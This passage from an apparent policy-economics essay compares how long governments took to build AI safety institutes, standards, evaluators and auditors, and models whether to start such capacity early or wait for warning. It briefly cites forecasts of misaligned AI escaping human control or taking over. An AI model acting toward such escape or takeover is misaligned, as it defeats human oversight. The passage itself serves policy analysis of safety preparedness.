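By February 2024, about ten months after the announcement, the institute had begun testing models before their release (Hogarth, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). In May 2024, 13 months after the announcement, it published its first evaluation alongside its *Fourth progress report* (2024). The evaluation covered models that were already public.

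*Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) reports that building the tests took thousands of hours. The institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 and over 30 by December 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). It published its first report on trends in AI capabilities in December 2025, two years and eight months after the original announcement. The report drew on two years of test results, so a larger budget could not have produced it much sooner.

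The thirteen-month figure is probably favourable. Britain was the first country to set up such an institute, the prime minister backed it, and it had more money than its counterparts. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023. A year later, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute therefore took about as long as the British one to publish its first evaluation.

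Congress, however, took much longer to decide what the American institute should be. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced the bill to put the institute into law only in June 2026, more than two and a half years after the announcement. By then the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a budget of up to $10 million for the year. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

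The European Commission set up the EU AI Office by a decision of January 2024 and said in May 2024 that the Office would have more than 140 staff. The Office's first major product was a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, a year and a half after the decision. The Office also has to enforce the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 but gave it power to fine those companies only from August 2026, two and a half years after its founding.

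### Technical standards

Standards take longer to build than institutes because companies, governments and experts have to agree on the text. The AI Act places duties on high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, but it leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. A company that follows the standards can presume it meets the corresponding duties.

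The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and lawmakers needed more than three years to pass it and bring it into force. The Commission saved some time by asking the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

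In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, saying that the standards were late and so were many of the national authorities that had to enforce the duties. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month.

That makes about four and a half years from the request for standards to the first date on which most companies must meet the high-risk duties, and more than six and a half years from the proposal of the Act. The second figure is less than the sum of the time to pass the law and the time for the standards, which is almost eight years, because the two periods overlapped by more than a year.

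The four and a half years are partly a political choice. The Commission's proposal set the new dates as the latest possible ones and would have let the duties begin sooner if the standards were ready. Companies can also use a standard voluntarily before any duty applies. Even so, the original plan allowed less than two years for writing the standards, and a planner who relied on it would have badly underestimated how long the work would take.

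### Researchers and evaluators

In 11 weeks, the British taskforce grew from one frontier AI researcher to a team with over 50 years of combined experience. It grew this quickly by hiring people trained elsewhere, including researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the non-profit Redwood Research.

Training new people takes far longer. In early 2024 the institute's 23 technical researchers averaged about seven years of frontier AI experience, if the published total of 168 years refers to them alone. A doctorate usually takes four to six years. Shorter courses such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for around three months, suit people who already have much of the technical background.

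The right lag to assume for expertise depends on who is hiring. One institute can recruit in a few months if it pays enough. If many governments, laboratories and auditors want the same people at once, most of them will have to wait for newly trained researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten countries besides Britain have already set up similar institutes, so the congestion that Heyes and Kapur describe in environmental policy could easily arise in AI safety.

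According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the taskforce found in 2023 that its hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because industry pay had risen sharply and industry work carried more prestige. Between February and May 2024, the institute added about two technical researchers a month. To reach its target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year, it needed to add nearly three a month from then on.

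The government has since found a way to pay more than its normal pay scales allow. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a job advertisement from August, offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, almost half of that is a "technical allowance" on top of the normal civil service salary. Applicants still face a written application, a work test, four interviews and then security clearance, which normally requires five years of living in the UK. The clearance requirement is harder to change than the salary, and it rules out many researchers who could otherwise start at once.

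The institute has also gained capacity through partner organisations. It had 11 by October 2023, according to Hogarth (2023), and over 20 by the following February. One of the first was ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Such partnerships let a new institute begin work before it is fully staffed, but they don't increase the total number of evaluators.

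### Outside auditors

A company can hire an auditor much faster than a government can build an institute. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord had no deadlines. President Trump named the heads of a task force on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and it had started work by mid-October. On 3 December it agreed dates with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each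 is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls 93 days after the accord. Setting the deadline took 65 of those days, which left four weeks for any company that had not already started looking for one.

The companies have promised to hire auditors "to monitor model safety", in White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Hiring them doesn't by itself produce an audit, and Stan points out that they have no deadline to finish. An auditor who starts in December may also have to wait until the end of January for the minimum standards against which to check the company.

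Someone also has to decide who is qualified to audit AI models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the problem is real. If auditing AI models comes to need its own accreditation rules, the experience with European standards suggests they could take years to write.

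### The lead times compared

The build times in the table start at the public announcement, founding decision or formal request, so they leave out most of the time spent deciding. For researchers, they start at the beginning of a career.

| Capacity | Start | First use | Years elapsed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, testing before release | April 2023 | By February 2024 | 0.8 | Hogarth |
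| UK institute, first published evaluation | April 2023 | May 2024 | 1.1 | AI Safety Institute |
| UK institute, first report on trends | April 2023 | December 2025 | 2.7 | Beaumont |
| US institute, first published evaluation | November 2023 | November 2024 | 1.0 | US and UK institutes' joint evaluation |
| EU AI Office, code of practice | January 2024 | July 2025 | 1.5 | European Commission |
| EU AI Office, power to fine | January 2024 | August 2026 | 2.5 | EU AI Act |
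| EU standards for high-risk systems | May 2023 | December 2027 (planned) | 4.5 | National Law Review |
| Researcher as experienced as the UK team's average | Start of career | | About 7 | Hogarth |
| Outside auditors, hiring | September 2026 | December 2026 (planned) | 0.3 | Stan |
| Outside auditors, first completed audit | September 2026 | No date | Unknown | Stan |

A single value of the lag h would be misleading for AI safety capacity, because some kinds take longer to build than others. A planner who needs a team that can run tests might assume about a year, while one who needs agreed standards should assume four or five years. If a project needs several kinds of capacity at once, its lag is that of the slowest one to build.

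### How far AI moves in the meantime

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first released in June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which was 5 points above the previous high and ahead of the earlier trend.

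At 14 points a year, the best score rises by about 15 points in the 13 months that the British institute needed to publish an evaluation. In the four and a half years that the European standards are taking, it would rise by 63 points, more than the 44-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2. Over a five-year doctorate, it would rise by 70 points. The longer projections are rough because they extend a two-year trend well beyond the data.

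In May 2024 the British institute wrote that the next generation of models might enable capable AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its August 2026 job advertisement describes models that can work through multi-step cyberattacks and operate independently for days. An evaluator who spent those 27 months building tests for chatbots would have finished with tests for the wrong kind of system.

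Evaluators also have little time to prepare once a new model exists. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the US government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). A month is enough to run existing tests, but the first British tests took most of a year to build.

The index measures what models can do on benchmarks, so it can't show how much safety capacity is enough. A gain of 14 points could bring a serious new danger or none. Models with the same score can also differ widely in practice. In November 2026 Epoch graded several models on tasks from its own work, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index.

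### Bodies that exist but lack power

The elapsed times are also too short if first use means being able to do the whole job. The British institute can test a model only if the developer lets it. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing to give it the power and independence it needed. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri found that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models and relied on the companies' goodwill. Its founding document had also said that the institute would not be a regulator or take responsibility for decisions to release models.

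Capacity can also shrink after it is built. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the director of the American centre resigned in July 2026 after three months in office, and that the head of its parent agency took over temporarily. In the same month, a new British government broke up the department that housed the AI Security Institute and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who warned that setting up a new organisation takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". The institute kept its staff and remit, so its delay may be much shorter, but a planner should still allow for some capacity being unavailable when a warning comes.

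### How much an emergency can shorten the lag

Governments can move faster when they think they have to. The British taskforce's 11 weeks of hiring came just before an international AI safety summit, with a fixed date and the prime minister's support. A planner who used only normal civil service recruitment times would have overestimated that lag.

The urgency sped up some stages more than others. After the first 11 weeks, the taskforce took about five more months to report that testing had begun and over eight to publish an evaluation. In an emergency, a bill that would otherwise spend years in committee could also pass within weeks, so urgency probably shortens decisions the most. It has the least effect on the time needed to train a researcher or collect two years of test results.

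AI may shorten some of these lags by helping to write and run tests. The British institute's job advertisement already lists using coding agents as a desirable skill. If tests become quick to build, the remaining delay will come mainly from obtaining legal powers, agreeing on standards and building up experienced staff, so this work is the most worth starting early.

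## Whether to start AI safety capacity before the risks are clear

A government can set up a team to test AI models in about a year, but agreeing on technical standards takes four or five. Whether to start either before the danger is clear also depends on how easily the government could stop, how much warning it will get, how bad it would be to finish late, and what it would learn by waiting.

No published model appears to include a building lag in the decision to invest in AI safety capacity. Economists have studied related questions, such as how fast to adopt AI, how much to spend on reducing its risks, and when a laboratory should do its safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes delays in detecting and responding to a secret AI advance, but it is about agreements to restrain AI, not building institutions. A planner therefore has to apply the general investment models to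 safety capacity one condition at a time.

### Stopping, closing and redeploying

An institute spends much of its money on salaries, which are paid year by year. A government that founds one therefore commits to perhaps a year's budget, not the cost of the whole programme. In the investment models, the option to abandon a project is valuable when payments come late in the project, which makes uncertainty a much weaker reason to wait.

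An AI safety institute is harder to pause than the project in Majd and Pindyck's model, which the investor can leave half-built at no cost. If the institute stops paying its researchers, they will take other jobs, and the government would later have to outbid the AI industry for their replacements. It is safer to assume that a government can abandon an institute but can't pause it. Draft standards and legal powers are easier to set aside for later, because a committee can shelve a half-finished text and a power to demand access to AI models costs little while nobody uses it.

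It is less clear that a government would close an institute it no longer needed. Britain and the United States have both renamed theirs, and Britain moved its institute when it broke up the parent department, but neither country has closed one. Two institutes about three years old are weak evidence, but they suggest that redirecting an institute is easier than closing it. The staff, at least, are much easier to redeploy than a steel plant, because companies, universities and other departments want the same skills.

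### How much warning to expect

Forecasts of very powerful AI differ by decades. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects forecasts of when AI will be able to do every economically valuable task better than people. Two sets of authors expect this in 2027. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032, two formal models give 2033 and 2040, and a survey of AI researchers gives 2047.

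These dates are for when AI reaches a certain level of ability, and serious harm could come earlier or later. AI might escape human control before it can do every job, and an expected date of 2047 is compatible with a substantial chance of a much earlier one. The planner's decision depends on the probability that harm comes before safety capacity started later would be ready, so the planner doesn't have to pick a date.

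Even a distant harm could arrive with little warning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a fast scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this scenario, three quarters of the danger comes after month 15.

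If governments treated the automation of software engineering as their warning, they would have about 15 months before most of the danger arrived. Britain took about five months after the release of ChatGPT to announce its taskforce, and another 13 months to publish an evaluation. A team built at that pace would be about three months late. Standards that take four and a half years would be more than three years late, even if governments requested them on the day of the warning.

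Other writers expect far more time. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the "AI as normal technology" view that AI's effects will be large but will spread gradually over decades. If so, almost any safety capacity could be built within the warning time, and waiting for the warning would be cheaper.

A warning is useful only once somebody recognises it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) gives the example of robots taking over individual tasks, which statistics on whole jobs may miss. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists the government's awareness of the situation as its first priority. A small monitoring team can therefore give earlier warning, leaving more time to build other safety capacity.

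Forecasts of harm very soon don't strengthen the case for every kind of capacity. If the harm is three years away, standards begun today would arrive 1.5 years late, and standards begun after a 15-month warning would arrive 3.25 years late. Starting now would save only 1.75 years of exposure, whereas a testing team begun today would be ready in time. Someone who expects the harm that soon should put quick projects ahead of slow ones.

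Postponing deployment can also shrink the gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a slow response need not leave people unprotected, because developers can wait to deploy until safeguards are ready. But unless developers wait voluntarily, someone needs the power to make them, and that power is also slow to build.

### What being late would have to cost

Take a programme that costs $500 million, which is five years at the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed for the American centre. By the break-even formula, starting now is cheaper on average than waiting if the total loss from being late is more than the cost times (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that the harm arrives. The table gives the yearly loss at which the two choices cost the same, in millions of dollars:

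| Probability of harm | One-year gap | Two-year gap | Four-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 4,750 | 2,375 |
| 10% | 4,500 | 2,250 | 1,125 |
| 25% | 1,500 | 750 | 375 |
| 75% | 167 | 83 | 42 |

These probabilities span the range of published estimates that Gan cites. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, the forecasting group Samotsvety gives 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the AI Futures Project gives 75% for its full-speed scenario. The break-even loss falls by a factor of 57 from the lowest probability to the highest.

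The length of the gap matters less, since quadrupling it only cuts the break-even loss to a quarter. A government that could finish building capacity within the warning time should still wait.

The loss is by far the most uncertain input. It might be a few hundred million dollars a year if better tests would have prevented some fraud, but it could be enormous if lives were at risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for the 340 million people in the United States. A $500 million programme would pay for itself if being ready on time removed one part in 68,000 of that risk.

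In most of the cases that Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified, even without counting future generations. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

Calculations like these are easy to misuse, because such a large loss would justify almost any programme with even a tiny effect. The loss in the formula is only the part of the damage AI might do that the new capacity would prevent, and nobody has measured how much an institute or a standard reduces the risk of catastrophe. Jones's result supports a large budget, but it doesn't establish whether to spend it now or after a warning if capacity started later would still be ready in time.

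### What waiting would teach

In the standard investment models, an investor learns just by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a similar assumption about AI. In its model, a new technology spreads through the economy, may turn out to be very harmful, and is sometimes impossible to remove once a sector has adopted it. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

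In their example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Society should then take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong and a short delay makes little difference in the long run.

The irreversible investment in this model is AI itself, so the value of waiting is a reason to adopt AI slowly, not to put off safety work. Years without a disaster also reveal little about the risk. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, five years without a disaster lower its probability only from 20% to about 16%, and 20 years to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption can become optimal. Safety capacity might then be worth building partly because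 it lets people benefit from AI sooner.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches different advice by assuming that harms come to light only through use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and can be withdrawn. Next period's payoffs count for 90% of this period's. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt AI when the probability of harm is below 25%. If using it fully for one period would reveal the truth, society should adopt it at any probability up to about 39%, accepting an expected loss at first in order to find out. (The formula printed in the draft gives 61%, but it has a sign error. The 39% follows from the payoffs in the proof.)

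Gans finds that if AI can't be withdrawn, the prospect of learning, whether through use or in the laboratory, makes an optimistic planner more cautious. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by use with learning by waiting. Restraint now then has option value, because it keeps open the choice to halt later.

In practice, somebody has to run tests to produce the laboratory evidence in these models. A government that waits without any testers will learn mainly from companies' own reports and from accidents, so it needs some safety capacity to learn much by waiting.

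Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a related choice for a firm, which can deploy AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait to see how good AI becomes. The pilot earns nothing directly, but unlike waiting, it builds skills the firm can use later. It is better than waiting only if those skills add more to the expected value of the later decision than the pilot costs.

In one of Tewari's examples, the pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's skill by half. If AI is likely to improve by 80%, the pilot is worth 0.117 and waiting is worth 0.014. Full deployment loses 0.098 because the installed system can absorb only a fifth of later improvements. The pilot would be worth running at any cost up to about 0.22. If AI is likely to improve by only 40%, the pilot loses 0.103 and the firm should wait. These numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI.

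A safety pilot can be judged by the same test as a firm's pilot, which is whether it leaves skills that outlast the current AI models. A team that learns how to design evaluations passes, but one that only refines an evaluation for a single chatbot probably doesn't. The size of the benefit in Tewari's model doesn't apply to safety, because the firm in the model can decline to adopt AI if it turns out badly, while a government can't opt out of a danger. The firm can also deploy as soon as it decides to, so its pilot saves no building time, and saving that time may be the main benefit of a safety pilot.

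Suppose a $50 million pilot would shorten the later $500 million programme by a year without reducing its cost, and waiting would otherwise leave a gap of at least a year. If the probability of harm is 10%, the pilot is worth its cost if the harm would cause a loss of more than $500 million a year. If the gap would be two years, starting the whole programme now is worthwhile only if the loss would be more than $2,250 million a year.

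### When safety knowledge itself takes time

Gan's model contains something close to a building lag. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, but extra computing power speeds it up only to a limited extent. If the laboratory moves all its computing power to safety, 20 times the usual share, it learns only 2.7 times as fast.

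A regulator wants to keep the monthly danger below a fixed limit. Without any safety knowledge, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times that limit. At the fastest rate of learning, reducing it to the limit takes 17.2 months. The regulator also can't allow more than a year's delay, because a rival might catch up, which leaves 30 months in all. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the danger limit and the deadline.

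Gan also compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability research effort into safety. Without the pause, the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
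| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if later research is much more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, starting at once achieves most of the reduction. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), finds that a laboratory should do more of its safety research early, relative to serving customers, unless that research's productivity more than roughly triples during the period.

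The lag in Gan's model differs somewhat from the lag in the investment models, because safety knowledge gives some protection as it grows, while a power plant supplies nothing until it opens. Gan's regulator also has to set the rule before finding out how productive safety research is, and gets no later information that would make waiting worthwhile. The model therefore has a lag but no value of waiting in the real-options sense. Its percentages also rest on a guess, fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger.

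### The case for starting now

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable to start building capacity, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI now while building the ability to regulate it well later. A government can then found an institute and train staff before deciding which rules it needs.

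Costly shortages strengthen this argument. For the electric utility in the earlier section, uncertainty about demand was a reason to build sooner when a shortage cost five times as much as idle capacity. But the argument applies only where capacity started later wouldn't be ready in time. A government that can assemble a testing team within the warning time has much less reason to hurry than one that needs new laws or standards.

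Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to develop AI far beyond human ability, counting only the interests of people alive today. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The plan works better if governments hire evaluators before the pause, because recruiting them during it would leave little time for safety work.

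Some protections work only if they exist before the harm. Gans describes a digital library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter. If someone later used AI to forge a document from before 2024, the missing time stamp would expose it. Nobody can add a genuine 2024 time stamp after the forgeries appear. Gans treats such projects as insurance. A sceptic can fairly reply that most safety capacity can still be built after the first incident, for example by a government hiring evaluators.

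Expertise also stays partly useful when AI changes. In Gan's calculations, losing half of early safety knowledge hardly changes the best starting date unless later research also becomes much more productive. But assuming that only half would be lost may be optimistic. If the dangerous systems work on different principles from today's, experience with today's could be worth very little.

Finally, some knowledge comes only from doing the work, as when the British institute spent thousands of hours learning to build its tests. Roberts and Weitzman showed that greater uncertainty is a reason to begin a research project if a cheap first stage reveals a lot, and the same reasoning applies here. AI companies and non-profits already do much of this work, though, and a government might learn from them more cheaply. But it can't learn from them how to use its own powers, such as the power to demand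 a model from an unwilling company.

### The case for waiting

Early capacity may be aimed at the wrong danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models run, which can leave those thresholds at the wrong level.

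The break-even loss rises sharply if the programme might be useless by the time it is needed. With a 10% probability of harm, the $500 million programme is worth starting now if being late would cost more than $4.5 billion in total. A 50% chance that the programme will be useless raises that figure to $9.5 billion, the same as if the probability of harm were only 5%. A 90% chance raises it to $49.5 billion.

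A government can reduce this risk by starting with capacity that is useful against many dangers, such as secure computers, legal access to models and people who know how to test them. This helps only up to a point, because staff still have to practise on existing AI, and an institute that has spent years on one danger may be slow to notice another.

Public bodies can also stay open after they are no longer needed. Suppose the government would keep an unneeded institute open for 20 years at $100 million a year. An unnecessary start then wastes $2 billion instead of $500 million, and the break-even loss from being late rises from $4.5 billion to $18 billion. The usual remedy is a law that closes the institute after five years unless legislators renew it. But legislators may renew it out of habit, and good candidates may avoid jobs at an institute that could soon close.

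Another, less visible drawback of early hiring is that a new institute may simply take experienced evaluators from other organisations already working on safety. This is a good reason to avoid a sudden hiring drive, but it hardly counts against training more people.

Perhaps the best argument for waiting is that AI tools will make the programme faster to build later. Lower costs alone would make little difference. If the programme cost half as much after a warning, the break-even loss would rise only from $4.5 billion to $4.75 billion, because a government that waited would probably never have to build it. But if AI shortened the work enough to fit within the warning time, waiting would be better however large the potential loss.

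But the same tools also speed up AI development. In Gan's scenario, capability research becomes 28 times as fast in 18 months, and AI advances through the upper half of its range of abilities in the last three months. A government with much better tools might write its tests in weeks, but its warning time might also have shrunk to weeks.
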